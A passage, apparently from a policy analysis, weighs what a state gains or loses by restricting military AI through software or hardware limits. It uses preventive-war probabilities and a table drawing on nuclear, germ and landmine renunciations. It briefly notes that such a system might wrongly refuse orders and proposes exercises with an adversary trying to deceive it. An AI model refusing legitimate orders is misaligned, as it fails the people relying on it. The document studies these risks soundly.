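The software restriction costs little and has little effect. The value of the hardware restriction depends on how rivals respond. The figure of −20 for R assumes that a preventive war would do $10 trillion of damage and that the restriction makes one less likely by 0.2 percentage points. If no rival was considering such a war, or none believed in the restriction, R would be zero and the state would lose $11 billion. The state breaks even if the restriction lowers the chance of war by 0.11 percentage points.

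The weapons cases help with some of these entries and leave others blank.

| | What the weapons cases suggest | What they leave blank |
|---|---|---|
| Value lost after substitutes | Nuclear weapons cover threats to survival, but not smaller attacks | How much better AI is than human planners, and how often it would wrongly refuse |
| Rivals' response | Rivals often disbelieve a promise and arm for their own reasons | Whether a believable restriction would prevent a preventive war |
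| Rebuilding time | Two to three years for germs or landmines | How far a rival's AI would advance in that time |
| Money saved | Little, or an extra expense | The price of building and testing the restriction |
| Diplomatic return | Usually modest | Whether anyone rewards a promise about software that they can't check |

Before committing itself, the state could run exercises to measure how often the system refused wrongly, provided that they included an opponent trying hard to deceive the system. No exercise can show whether a frightened rival would believe the restriction, and for hardware renunciations the benefit of being believed outweighs all the losses combined.
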